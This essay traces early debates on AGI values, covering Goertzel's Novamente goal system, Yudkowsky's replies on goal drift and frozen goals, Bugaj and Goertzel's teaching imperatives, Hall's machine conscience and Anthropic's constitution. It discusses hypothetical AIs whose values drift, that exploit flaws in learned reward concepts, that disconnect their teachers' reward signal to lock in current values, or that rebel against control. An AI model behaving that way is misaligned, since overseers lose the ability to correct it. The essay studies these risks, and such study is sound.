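Goertzel did not want AGIs to feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep. But he also pointed out that for an AGI whose basic value is life in general, valuing human life might be a derived rule, with about the same standing that valuing cows has for us. Such a rule might not protect humans, since many people who value life still eat beef. The separate entry for human happiness and existence would help only if the AGI learned it.

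Keeping itself healthy differs from the other Easy values because Goertzel thought an AGI could, in theory, do without it, since a machine that saw itself doing good and useful things would come to value itself for that reason. Yudkowsky's design used a similar idea in making survival a subgoal. But the essay's only experimental finding is that the team's early prototypes needed the health goal anyway. A simple system has to know at once that using up all its memory is bad, and cannot work this out from the eventual harm to other living beings.

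Goertzel suggested that builders might remove the goal once the system had matured. But he also expected the Easy values to be the most durable, so this one might be hard to remove from a machine that can rewrite itself and aims to stay healthy.

### The PleasureNode

Novamente stored its knowledge in a network of nodes and links. One node, the PleasureNode, was loosely equivalent to the chemical and electrical signals that produce pleasure in a brain, and the system's simplest goal was to increase this node's satisfaction. Because some activities bring pleasure quickly and others much later, a system that tried to maximise its long-term pleasure would have to invent many subgoals, some with no obvious connection to pleasure. Goertzel thought happiness would be a complicated pattern of activity across the whole system, so he did not equate it with the PleasureNode.

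The Easy values are wired in directly. Without anyone having to be present, the node's satisfaction rises when the system creates a new pattern, when the patterns it knows are diverse, and when it preserves old patterns that have been valuable to it.

The Hard values cannot work this way at first. Goertzel's team could not write code to make Novamente feel pleasure when people were happy, because it could not tell when they were. Humans are born with a lot of circuitry for recognising faces, which helps them notice each other's moods. Novamente had no comparable senses, and the team had put off building them for at least a couple of years. Goertzel warned that an AGI might become superhuman at mathematics or analysing weather data without ever learning to tell whether a person, "let alone a mouse", was happy.

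An engineer could wait until the system had grown its own concept of human happiness, then connect that concept to the PleasureNode. Goertzel thought this would probably fail. Novamente would spread a concept over many nodes and links, and over the patterns of activity they set off in the whole system. The engineer would have trouble finding the concept, and connecting it to the PleasureNode might change it. Even if the connection worked, Goertzel expected later self-modifications to undo it. An infant AGI has no such concept to connect, and by the time it has one, its mind may be too complicated for anyone to alter usefully.

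In a 2001 passage that Yudkowsky quoted in his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones as their innate emotional values, so no one would have to search a mature mind for the right concept. But the complex machines would also inherit the simple machines' mistakes about happiness, and a powerful optimiser may find it easier to exploit such a mistake than to make anyone happy. Yudkowsky's example of a universe full of tiny smiley faces illustrates this problem.

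Goertzel preferred training. Teachers would directly raise the PleasureNode's satisfaction when the system was around living things or happy people. After enough repetitions, the system should learn that these are valuable. He thought Yudkowsky's explicit training in Friendliness might be worthwhile, but wanted to spend at least as much effort on broader lessons, such as the value of life.

This gives the two groups of values very unequal support. The Easy values reward the machine whenever it finds a pattern. The Hard values reward it when a teacher sends the signal, and Goertzel did not explain what would sustain them once the teachers stopped. An animal trained with food often loses interest in the trick when the food runs out. The imbalance also matters for his later principle, because growth is close to an Easy value, while choice looks Hard, since a machine must learn what a being with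 a will is before it can respect one. A machine built on this plan would pursue growth automatically but depend on its teachers to instill respect for choice, which restrains growth.

### Why abstract values were supposed to last

Goertzel put abstract values at the top because of his theory that a mind is a dual network. In this theory, concepts form a hierarchy, with the most abstract at the top, and a web of associations runs across it. In general, the part of the mind that deals with a broad concept has a good deal of control over the parts that deal with the narrower concepts under it. The part concerned with living things, for example, would have some control over the parts concerned with humans and with cows. A mind's values are one region of this network, and its basic values are near the top of that region.

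Goertzel believed that the dual network was an attractor for complex systems, so an AGI that kept rewriting itself would soon arrange its values in that form. If abstract values were already above concrete ones, they could stay roughly where they were. But Yudkowsky's design put Friendliness above more general aims, such as creating new ideas. Goertzel thought the AGI would turn this structure upside down, and he wrote that starting with it was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later on.

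He expected the Easy values to drift least, followed by the Hard values, then "be good to humans", then rules as specific as "abortion is wrong". He thought the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival" if they were placed under suitable abstract values.

Even if this ranking is correct, it is little comfort to people who have to live with the machine. The values Goertzel expected to last best are mostly about patterns, and a machine can create new and diverse patterns without any people around. The values that would protect people rank lower. His argument is a reason to expect the machine to keep its general character, but that character might not include much concern for us.

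Goertzel's own examples of human values also fit the theory badly. He suggested that "value and protect children" may be a basic human value, with a clear source in mammalian biology, and he was certain that valuing oneself is one. Both are fairly concrete, yet they have outlasted many changes in moral codes. He could reply that humans cannot rewrite their own brains, so the attractor could not have rearranged our values. But no other mind had rewritten itself either, so his claim about self-modification had almost no direct evidence. Goertzel acknowledged that the dual network was "merely an hypothesis", though he thought his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments.

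### Yudkowsky's reply: two kinds of hierarchy

In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, posted to SL4 on 6 May 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the inference "conflates event structure and category structure". He thought he could see where Goertzel had got the idea, because the Novamente manuscript was full of little arrows showing simpler patterns dominating more complex ones.

Category structure sorts things by kind. Milk is a drink, and a drink is a substance. Event structure links things by what leads to what. A trip to the shop leads to having milk, which leads to breakfast. A goal system such as Yudkowsky's follows event structure, so a supergoal need not be more abstract than the subgoals that serve it. People often want something very general for the sake of something particular. A father may work for money so that his daughter can have an operation.

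Yudkowsky also doubted that goals are concentrated at the top of the category hierarchy. He thought they mostly concern what psychologists call basic-level categories (unrelated to Goertzel's basic values). These are roughly the most abstract categories that people can still picture and whose members they can handle in the same way. Most people can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but they cannot picture furniture in general. Yudkowsky argued that we choose goals at this level because they are easy to think about, and because we evolved so that the regularities most useful to us occur at this level.

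He thought that much of Friendliness is already at this level for humans, and that an AI might come to see it the same way with some help from its programmers. Even if the central ideas stayed highly abstract, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping them stable as long as the AI kept getting feedback, if only from a programmer with a yes/no button, and its abstract categories had known connections to concrete things it could perceive and act on.

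The distinction between the two hierarchies is convincing, because how a mind sorts its concepts does not determine what it wants for its own sake. Goertzel did link the two by claiming that control follows abstraction, but this was a hypothesis about minds that nobody had built.

Yudkowsky's positive case is weaker. He took the basic level from human psychology, where it depends on our senses and hands, but an AGI might divide up the world quite differently. Three days earlier he had himself warned SL4 against expecting a Friendly AI to behave like anything already familiar. His first condition also requires somebody to press the button, but Goertzel was asking what would happen after people could no longer understand or control the machine.

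### How a small error could grow

Goertzel had another argument for instability that does not rely on the dual network. In March 2002 he posted *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a first draft of a section of the Novamente book, to SL4. In it he explained how to give Novamente something close to the goal system that Yudkowsky wanted. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but its programmers could keep a node called MaximizeFriendliness constantly active and encourage the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of that one. Goertzel doubted that this arrangement would last.

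Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will revise itself in ways that increase Friendliness. Goertzel supposed that one of those revisions contains a small error, which leaves the AI slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. The AI, still trying to be Friendly, then plans and checks its next revision with this poorer judgment. Goertzel thought an error of this kind was almost inevitable at some point, but he did not know how likely such errors were to build up.

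Suppose, for illustration, that an AI loses 1% of its remaining understanding of Friendliness with each revision. After n revisions, 0.99ⁿ of its original understanding remains, which is about 90% after ten revisions, 37% after a hundred and 5% after three hundred.

A constant rate of loss may be too optimistic, since Goertzel worried that a worse judge would make worse revisions. If the loss starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth with each revision, about 12% remains after fifty revisions, compared with 61% at the constant rate. But errors can also cancel. If each error is as likely to undo an earlier mistake as to add to it, a hundred errors of one percentage point will typically leave the AI about ten points from where it began.

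A designer might try to prevent drift by giving the AI a second goal, never to let its concept of Friendliness change substantially. Goertzel thought this would be very difficult, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. Suppose the Friendliness node has a link to "harm", and a revision elsewhere makes the AI count only physical injury as harm. The Friendliness node and its link would be unchanged, but the AI would no longer object to humiliating people.

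The Easy values are less exposed to this problem, since a formula for counting patterns does not depend on the machine's concept of harm. But as Goertzel recognised in 2006, the amount of pattern depends on what counts as simple for the machine, and a revision could change that as well.

Goertzel's remedy was to keep the AI among people. Humans who frequently talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions of their concepts, which he considered a key aspect of culture. An AI that belonged to a community of friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human notion of Friendliness. He thought it quite possible that nothing else would work, but added that this was not a "demonstrable panacea".

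Suppose that in the 1% example, contact with people restores half of whatever is missing after every ten revisions. In the long run, the share x just after a correction satisfies

x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.91. The AI's understanding falls to about 83% before each correction and returns to about 91% after it, however many revisions follow. If people restore only a tenth of what is missing each time, it moves between about 49% and 54%. Even weak correction stops the slide toward zero.

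But the correction has to keep pace with the revisions. In a hard takeoff, an AI might revise itself a thousand times between one conversation and the next, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.004%. People would then be teaching Friendliness almost from scratch to a machine that no longer had much reason to listen. Goertzel's remedy is therefore much better suited to a soft takeoff. It also assumes that people would influence the AI more than the AI influenced them. Companions who share definitions can all drift together, and a far more intelligent member of the group might have the most influence on the direction.

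### Drift or freezing

In a message of 19 February 2002, Yudkowsky had worried about nearly the opposite problem, that an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when people would consider them stupid or wrong. An AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and by that standard almost every change looks bad. Similarly, someone who loves his children would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to them, even if it left him contented. This was one reason Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its current goals as an approximation that might be mistaken.

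On 3 May he replied to a later message in which Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. Goertzel recalled that heuristic arguments about the stability of weather had been popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s, and he expected intuitions about goal systems to prove no more reliable.

Yudkowsky questioned whether a Friendly AI should be thought of as a complex nonlinear system, since it would be a mind making choices. He wrote that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drifting "won't be looking at the forces that make it more than random drift". If the designers had done their job, an observer should see a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself.

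In the 1% example, the AI would therefore correct itself. An AI that treats its idea of Friendliness as a hypothesis can compare it with what people say and do, find the error and repair it. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the drift argument, but a weaker one if the error has damaged the judgment the AI needs to find it. Yudkowsky's answer also assumes that the designers have succeeded, and Goertzel doubted that anyone yet knew how to tell. Yudkowsky himself complained of a "horrible double bind", because nobody can use moral arguments to create a Friendly AI without already having one that listens to them.

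That December, Yudkowsky applied his worry about frozen goals to Hibbard's proposal, arguing that a goal system driven by simple reinforcement would delete that reinforcement as soon as it could modify itself. A machine with goals has a reason to disconnect a signal that could later change them. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Hibbard (2002) welcomed the idea that the values would stay fixed. He argued that the machine would predict how each change might affect its values and refuse the harmful ones, which would lock it into serving human happiness. He found it interesting that Goertzel had raised exactly the opposite objection.

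Hibbard's answer works only if the values are right when the machine locks them in. Novamente could have the same problem. If it gained the power to rewrite itself halfway through its moral education, it might disconnect its teachers from the PleasureNode and keep its half-learned values permanently.

The same machine could drift and then freeze. Its values may drift while it cannot foresee the effects of its revisions, and once it can, it will try to keep whatever values it then has. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky thought that by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly. Its values might drift until it was intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its own revisions, and then they would freeze forever. In the 1% example, an AI that reached this stage after twenty revisions would permanently keep about 82% of its original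 understanding, and one that took two hundred would keep about 13%.

Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem the same year in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, which announced a speculative paper that treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mathematical mapping to a goal. The paper represented goals that refer to themselves, such as "help people, and keep this whole goal", with hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves. He tentatively concluded that goals humans care about might plausibly survive repeated self-modification, a more hopeful view than he had held in 2002. But he wrote that he had proved nothing, and that it was still unresolved how severe goal drift would be in practice.

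Nick Tarleton, who commented on the post, doubted that a machine would gain anything from an extra goal of preserving its goals. Suppose an AI can provide 90 units of help if it keeps its goal of helping people, but forecasts that giving up the goal would bring about 100. An extra goal that makes it refuse loses 10 units of help if the forecast is right, and saves 90 if the forecast is wrong and giving up the goal would lead to no help at all. Refusing is therefore better on average if the chance of such a mistake is above 10%.

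Tarleton argued that the AI can anticipate this as well as its designers can. If it knows its forecasts are this unreliable, it will keep its goal even without the extra one. The extra goal is useful only to an AI that is badly biased or less intelligent than a human, and Tarleton thought the designers of such an AI would have much bigger problems. But Goertzel's drift argument was about an AI whose judgment had worsened without its noticing. An extra goal might stop that AI from abandoning Friendliness outright, but it would not stop the meaning of Friendliness from shifting.

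### What language models have changed

Goertzel expected an AGI to have great trouble recognising happiness, but for language models this is no longer the main obstacle. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can usually recognise from a description whether people are happy or whether a plan would hurt them. It learns these concepts while learning to predict text, before its developers train it to behave in a particular way. The developers can therefore teach the Hard values to a system that already has the concepts, which solves half of Goertzel's timing problem. The other half remains because the system is already very complicated by then.

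Making the system care about people's happiness is a separate problem. Con artists are often very good at recognising what makes people happy. Similarly, a model can use its understanding of harm to avoid hurting someone or to write a crueller insult. Developers therefore still have to connect the concept to the system's goals, which is the job Goertzel gave to his teachers.

There is less evidence about drift, because language models do not redesign their own goal systems in ordinary use. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) examined the related problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. They wrote that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, but proposed a way they might arise later. A model might step back from its task and reconsider its priorities, and if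 its preferences were also unstable, the new priorities might not be the ones its developers had trained. Its values could then change without the model rewriting its own goal system, the possibility Goertzel and Yudkowsky were arguing about in 2002.

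## How the teaching was supposed to work

In 2002 Goertzel described little more than a teacher who rewards an AGI when it is around happy people. He later worked out a fuller upbringing with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2007), they considered an AGI of roughly human intelligence that is still learning ethics from the people around it. They argued that teachers should live by the principles they teach, because the AGI would learn a great deal by copying its teachers.

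### Lessons, signals and the first cap

Bugaj and Goertzel wanted a young AGI to grow up among people. They thought a list of rules would not be enough, since much of ethics lies in applying a rule to a particular case. "I will not harm humans" doesn't settle what a machine should do when one person attacks another. They tried adding that it should then save as many people as possible with the least harm, but people who commit genocide also say they are protecting humanity. A rule to oppose whoever strikes first fails when someone strikes first to stop an enemy who has promised to destroy them. They concluded that an ethical agent needs a network of considerations, built through lessons and experience. An AGI would weigh these considerations roughly as people do only if it had shared many of their experiences.

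The method was imitative-reinforcement-corrective learning, which Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) applied to virtual animals in *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*. Suppose a teacher wants a virtual dog to fetch a ball. She demonstrates fetching several times. The software tries candidate procedures for moving the dog and scores each one by how closely the result resembles her examples. Her praise or scolding is further evidence of which procedures are good. She can also change the procedure directly by correcting the dog while it is acting, perhaps showing it where to drop the ball. The software searches for better procedures either by hillclimbing, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help, or by an evolutionary method that builds new candidates from the most successful old ones.

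For moral lessons, Bugaj and Goertzel added reasoning. Teachers would ask the AGI to imagine what other people think and feel. They would also put it in real situations where it had to make a moral choice, then reward or reproach it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also wanted the teacher to explain each verdict. Otherwise an AGI scolded for grabbing a toy might conclude that it should never touch toys, or that it should avoid getting caught.

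This schooling was to begin with a capped AGI, one whose hardware or software limits its intelligence to a set level. Bugaj and Goertzel wrote that "only a truly irresponsible AGI development team" would skip this step. If the AGI's intelligence later rose slowly, people could go on teaching it. A hard takeoff would not allow this, so the AGI would need empathy and a flexible set of principles before it got free access to its own code. Nobody could know how soon after that a takeoff might begin. Removing the cap is therefore the most important decision in the procedure, but Bugaj and Goertzel did not say what the AGI must do before its developers remove it.

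The cap also fits badly with their views on how people should treat an AGI. They considered depriving an AGI of its freedom, including the freedom to modify itself, one of the worst wrongs. They tentatively thought that builders could ethically prevent self-modification only by making a system that had neither the ability nor the desire for it. They doubted that this was feasible, because an intelligent system could learn programming and use the same tools as people. One could defend the cap by comparing it to childhood, since parents restrict their children without wronging them, but parents know roughly when childhood will end.

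### The five imperatives

Bugaj and Goertzel started from the Golden Rule and arrived at five imperatives, which they meant to apply equally to AGIs and to the people who deal with them.

Their version of the Golden Rule, the imitability imperative, is to act so that you would be glad to have others imitate you in comparable situations. Judging which situations are comparable takes some intelligence. A sensible reading of the Golden Rule tells parents to look after a helpless baby and hope for the same care in old age, while a literal one would forbid them to change the baby's nappy, since they don't want the baby to change theirs. An AGI that learns by imitation will copy cruelty and hypocrisy as readily as kindness, so its teachers have to behave the way they tell it to behave. They also have to treat the AGI as they would want it to treat them if it became the stronger party.

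For this reason Bugaj and Goertzel objected to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to obey humans. They called such obedience robot slavery and argued that it would corrupt the humans who gave the orders, and that an AGI raised under it might come to resemble a "bratty or malicious teenager" with a great deal of power.

The comprehensibility imperative requires people to act so that others can understand their principles. An AGI that watches its teachers has to guess the principle behind what they do, and several may fit. Teachers should make their principles easy to guess, and they need to explain why other people often break them. But comprehensibility has limits, because a parent who acted only on principles that a two-year-old could understand would be a bad parent.

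Under experiential groundedness, nobody should expect an agent to follow a principle until it has seen many examples of that principle in action. An AGI needs examples because it judges new cases partly by analogy with old ones. A logic-based system also needs them to help it choose which of many possible chains of reasoning to follow. Teachers therefore have to supply the examples before they blame the AGI for breaking the principle. Watching other people helps a lot, because an agent meets relatively few cases in its own life.

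The fourth imperative is Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they would want as universal laws. Bugaj and Goertzel thought it more precise than the Golden Rule but impossible to apply literally in everyday life. It is still a useful test for teachers. For example, a teacher who deceives a young AGI for its own good should ask whether she would accept an AGI deceiving humans for their own good.

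Logical coherence means that the principles should fit together as a whole and perhaps even follow from one another. Bugaj and Goertzel expected this to matter more for an AGI than for most people, especially if it relied on logic or probability theory. Teachers have to avoid contradicting themselves, but Goertzel and Pitt saw some value in apparent contradictions, because an AGI that asks about one may learn of an exception that nobody had thought to mention.

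Nobody can satisfy all five imperatives at once. Someone taking a frightened dog to the vet may be acting on a principle they would want as a universal law, but the dog will not understand it. Bugaj and Goertzel treated ethics as balancing several objectives, with the balance changing from one situation to the next. They gave no weights, just as Goertzel had given none for joy, growth and choice. They also accepted that thoughtful agents would reach different judgments, so a teacher could follow all their advice and still be surprised by what the AGI decided.

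Bugaj and Goertzel also considered an objection to creating an AGI at all. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued that early AGIs would be badly built and might suffer in ways we could neither understand nor predict. They replied that builders should make only AGIs that can communicate their states of mind from the start, and they thought imitative learning would help with this. This would make suffering easier to notice, but only after it had begun. An AGI that learns by imitation might also copy the way people talk about pain without feeling any.

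### Four stages of ethical development

At AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel and Bugaj presented a theory of how such an AGI would mature. They borrowed most of it from research on children and students.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had linked moral judgment to general intellectual growth. He found that young children judge an act mainly by how much damage it does, while older children pay more attention to the motive (Crain, *Theories of Development*, 1985). Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work by interviewing children and adolescents about moral dilemmas. His six stages run from avoiding punishment and serving oneself, through meeting social expectations and following rules, to abstract and universal principles (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026). Kohlberg made reason and justice the main components of morality (EBSCO, *Moral Development*), while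 Carol Gilligan put more weight on empathy and personal relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj wanted an AGI to develop both kinds of judgment. They also used William Perry's account of how students move from believing that authorities know all the right answers to weighing different views in context.

| Stage | Thinking it requires | Ethics at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Empathy comes and goes, with no consistent regard for others |
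| Conventional | Concrete | Understands the Golden Rule, fairness and law; feels most for those like itself |
| Mature | Formal, able to handle abstractions | Makes its principles coherent and uses reason to extend or restrain empathy |
| Enlightened | Reflexive, able to examine its own mind | Distrusts moral certainty and is open to revising its deepest beliefs |

Before an AGI can move to the next stage, its general intelligence has to improve, and it has to connect what it has learned by different means. It cannot work out a coherent set of principles until it can reason about abstractions. In the 2008 theory, it reaches the mature stage only by thoroughly integrating logical and empathic judgment. Goertzel and Pitt later extended this requirement to six kinds of memory, including memories of past episodes, habits, explicit facts and the system's own goals. They wanted teachers to match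 lessons to the AGI's stage, so it would learn to share with its peers before anyone explained justice to it.

Suppose a young AGI in a virtual playground has the only ball, and another player wants it. At the pre-ethical stage, the AGI sometimes gives up the ball because it has seen its teacher share or because she praised it last time. On other days it keeps the ball and ignores the other player. The teacher demonstrates sharing again, praises the AGI when it shares, and tells it how the other player feels.

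At the conventional stage, the AGI takes turns. It knows it would want a turn itself, and it complains when others break the rule. But it may share more readily with another AI than with a human whose moods it finds hard to read. Its teacher can introduce it to many different players and have it wait while they take their turns.

Next, the teacher gives the AGI a case where the rule works badly. One player is first in the queue, but another has to leave in five minutes. An AGI at the mature stage can see that the rule exists to give everyone a fair chance, and it might ask the first player to wait. It also considers whether it would want everyone to make exceptions like this, since people could easily lie about having to leave.

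At the enlightened stage, the AGI might notice a bias in its own idea of fairness. It never gets tired and can play all night, so splitting turns equally is a smaller sacrifice for it than for a person with one free hour. It might then give up some of its turns and revise the principle that turns should be equal.

That last step is risky. Goertzel and Bugaj wanted the most advanced AGI to be open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs through experience, reason or empathy, so its values could drift if its judgment went wrong. Qualified teachers would also be scarce. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* describes Kohlberg's fourth stage, which centres on rules and social order, as dominant among humans and his sixth as rare, so most teachers would be trying to raise an AGI to a level they had not reached themselves. Goertzel returned to the stages in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021),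 where he thought they helped to give a "reasonably clear vision" of the path but warned that the details could cause problems.

Language models complicate the idea that a machine must go through the stages in order. *Vertical Moral Growth* reports that training on just 50 expert-validated dilemmas brought GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to consistent reasoning at Kohlberg's sixth stage. GPT-4o had already been trained on a vast amount of moral argument, without first learning through experiences such as sharing a ball. Goertzel and Pitt would probably have called this ungrounded knowledge, because they expected that an AGI would have trouble connecting abstract principles to the rest of its world if it learned them too early. The result doesn't settle whether they were right, since a model can reason well about a dilemma and still act badly.

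### What Novamente built

Novamente intended to start with virtual pets. In September 2007, according to HowStuffWorks, Novamente and the Electric Sheep Company announced plans to put AI agents into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where the agents would develop by interacting with people. Virtual bodies were cheap, and Ugotrade, a website that interviewed Goertzel that year, pointed out that robots had often proved very costly and slow to work with.

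Digital Trends reported that the company planned to begin with dogs and monkeys and expected to release them in 2008. The animals' preset goals included finding food, getting exercise, seeking novelty, avoiding danger and receiving rewards and love from their owners. None of these is an ethical goal. A dog that wants its owner's approval may behave well while she is watching, but it has no reason of its own to care whether she is happy.

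The teaching method existed, and by 2008 the team had described in detail how virtual animals could learn behaviour through it. Moral education was still only a plan. There is no sign that anyone had by then measured ethical learning in one of these systems or tested whether an agent moved from one ethical stage to the next.

Four years later, Goertzel and Pitt still wrote that they planned to have human players teach ethics to game characters. The characters ran on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project Goertzel had helped start. The characters' motives included getting energy, reducing uncertainty and having company, and the team had not chosen any of them specifically to promote friendliness.

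Others took up the idea of raising an AI. *Raising AI* (2014) mentions a proposal to put early AGIs in a human-like preschool and judge their intelligence and stage of development there. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that coding even a child's knowledge by hand would be nearly impossible. That is a good reason to let a machine learn about the world, but it doesn't show that the machine will learn to care about people.

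### Is an AI enough like a child?

A baby is inclined to bond with its carers and respond to their faces long before anyone explains kindness to it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that loving parents can raise a kind child only because evolution has built the child's brain to respond to love in this way. A happy childhood would not change the goals of an AI that wanted only paperclips.

He compared this to an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows thick fur, because it also has to detect the cold. Similarly, he thought an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly would be harder to build than one that is kind regardless.

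The comparison works if the builders know how to specify kindness. Goertzel thought they did not, so he wanted to teach it to the AI. Yudkowsky's own design also relied on teachers. A learner can be simpler than a finished product when the environment supplies most of the content. For example, a program that learns any language from examples might be shorter than one that contains all of French. But that program still has to be good at learning languages, and nobody had shown how to build one that was good at learning to be kind.

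Armstrong made the same objection in 2012. In *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, he criticised speakers at that year's AGI conference for projecting a child's mind onto an alien one. He feared that an AI would form the wrong idea of "human" or "suffering" because it lacked knowledge so obvious to people that they would never think to teach it. One reader added that sociopaths have almost the same brain as everyone else, yet an ordinary upbringing does not reliably give them ordinary values. If good parenting can fail because of so small a difference, we can hardly rely on it to work for a machine that shares none of our biology.

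Another reader estimated that an AI would need at least ten petabytes of good examples to acquire human values. That estimate is probably far too high for the part that children inherit. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, and only some of it concerns social behaviour. A builder might therefore need to supply relatively little information, but would have to know which information to supply. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that cognitive scientists were still a long way from mapping the instincts that make child-rearing work.

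Goertzel expected an OpenCog system to become loving and ethical if people taught it to be. He told Armstrong that he based this on his knowledge of how OpenCog worked, not on an analogy with children. The system stored its goals explicitly, along with probabilities linking each goal to particular actions in particular contexts. He thought that while a system was young and doing simple things, the team could look at those links to check that it was learning what they meant to teach. He conceded that the links would be harder to understand in a complex system. He said his team was too busy building OpenCog to write out the argument in detail.

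This is a fair answer to the charge of naivety. Since at least his 2004 essay, Goertzel had wanted to build ethics into the architecture as well as teach it, and Novamente's capacity for imitation was meant to serve some of the purposes of a child's instincts. But imitation mostly copies behaviour, so an AI might learn to comfort a crying person because it has seen others do it, without caring whether the person feels better.

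Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to our ability to breathe in time with the people around us, which a robot or chat program lacks. They concluded that giving such a machine a human-like system of motives might have unpredictable results, and recommended clear, fairly stable top-level goals instead. Their recommendation is sensible, but it gives up much of what made the comparison with children reassuring.

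The comparison weakens Bugaj and Goertzel's warnings as well as their hopes. They expected an oppressed AGI to rebel like a teenager, but humans also inherit their capacity for resentment, and Yudkowsky doubted that any programmer would write the code for it. Bugaj and Goertzel still had some reason to worry, because an AGI that learned from people could pick up rebellion by imitation.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

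Before its moral training begins, a language model has already learned from human writing that contains many examples of kindness and cruelty, and of people arguing about both. These provide part of the large stock of examples that Bugaj and Goertzel thought an ethical agent needed, though they come from text rather than the model's own experience.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules and gives reasons for most of what it asks. Anthropic trains Claude on the document, and Claude also uses it to produce training material, such as example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

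Anthropic's approach to Claude has much in common with Bugaj and Goertzel's. They wanted teachers to explain their principles and argue for them convincingly enough that an AGI able to change its mind would keep them. Anthropic likewise hopes that Claude will come to endorse its values as its own. The company takes seriously the possibility that Claude's interests matter morally, and says it will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

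But Claude does not grow up beside a few teachers whose conduct it can watch for years, and it does not have to master sharing before it is taught about justice. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Bugaj and Goertzel thought an advanced mind would reject simple lists of prohibitions once it examined them. Anthropic gives reasons for its prohibitions, but wants Claude to keep to them even when it cannot answer an argument against them.

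The sharpest difference concerns symmetry. For now, the constitution asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, generally above its other ethical values, and humans accept no such duty towards Claude. This demands less than Asimov's law of obedience, because Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. But it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and might give Claude bad values without Claude or anyone else noticing. Bugaj and Goertzel wanted to cap a young AGI partly because its lessons might fail. Their cap would have worked whether or not the AGI agreed with it, whereas Anthropic is trying to teach Claude to value the restriction, and that lesson could fail too.

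## Hall's machine conscience

People may be able to restrict a young machine, but Hall doubted that a special instruction to protect humans would last once the machine was smarter than they are. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) proposed instead giving machines a conscience, with an ethics that would be as valuable to them as to us. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who chaired the Foresight Institute, strongly recommended the essay. In *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, the institute asked its readers whether Hall should expand the essay into a book, and he published *Beyond AI* in 2007.

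### Moral codes as grammars

Hall began with how people acquire their morals. Most absorb moral rules from the people around them, as they absorb the grammar of their native language, and usually apply both without thinking. Few reason their way to an ethical theory. By 2000 many researchers believed that the human brain has structures that prepare a child to learn a language and limit the forms a language can take. Hall argued that the brain has similar structures for learning a moral code. Moral codes vary between cultures, as languages do, but they have a lot in common underneath.

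Hall extended the comparison to people who start without a shared code. Adults who must work together without a common language improvise a simple pidgin, which later speakers can develop into a full language called a creole. Hall thought people could produce a serviceable new morality in much the same way. This makes the ability to learn codes more important to a machine's builder than any particular code.

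Unlike grammar, a moral code often requires people to act against their own interests. Hall attributed this to competition between groups. Suppose every family in a village can gain by grazing another goat on the common pasture, but too many goats will ruin it. A taboo against owning more than ten goats will save the pasture, even if the villagers believe the taboo came from a god and know nothing about soil. The village prospers, and its neighbours imitate it or lose land to it. If the rules that groups happen to adopt do more good than harm on average, genes that dispose people to obey rules and punish rule-breakers will spread too.

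Hall concluded that "the codes are smarter than the people are", because a code can reflect long-term effects that none of its followers understand. He therefore distrusted plans to replace inherited rules with a general aim such as the good of the group. He wrote that people who revise their own morals start by making them more convenient, and he blamed such tinkering for the catastrophes of some socialist experiments. He thought computer simulation might eventually help people improve on tradition, provided the models allowed for the way limited minds adopt and follow rules.

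This is a good reason to be careful with old rules, but an evolved code can reflect more than its followers understand about what keeps their group going and still be terrible for everyone else. Hall measured a code's success by how numerous, enviable and militarily powerful the society following it became, and by how far the society's ideas spread. The village with the goat taboo might also have a rule permitting it to enslave its neighbours, and that rule could help it prosper just as much. Hall cited slavery as an example of how a viable code can give people very different standing.

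### What the conscience would do

Asimov's fictional robots have a law against harming humans built into their circuits. Hall thought real machines would not keep such a law, or any other special-case instruction, for long. He expected them to find the loopholes, reinterpret the words or reprogram themselves once they were smarter than us.

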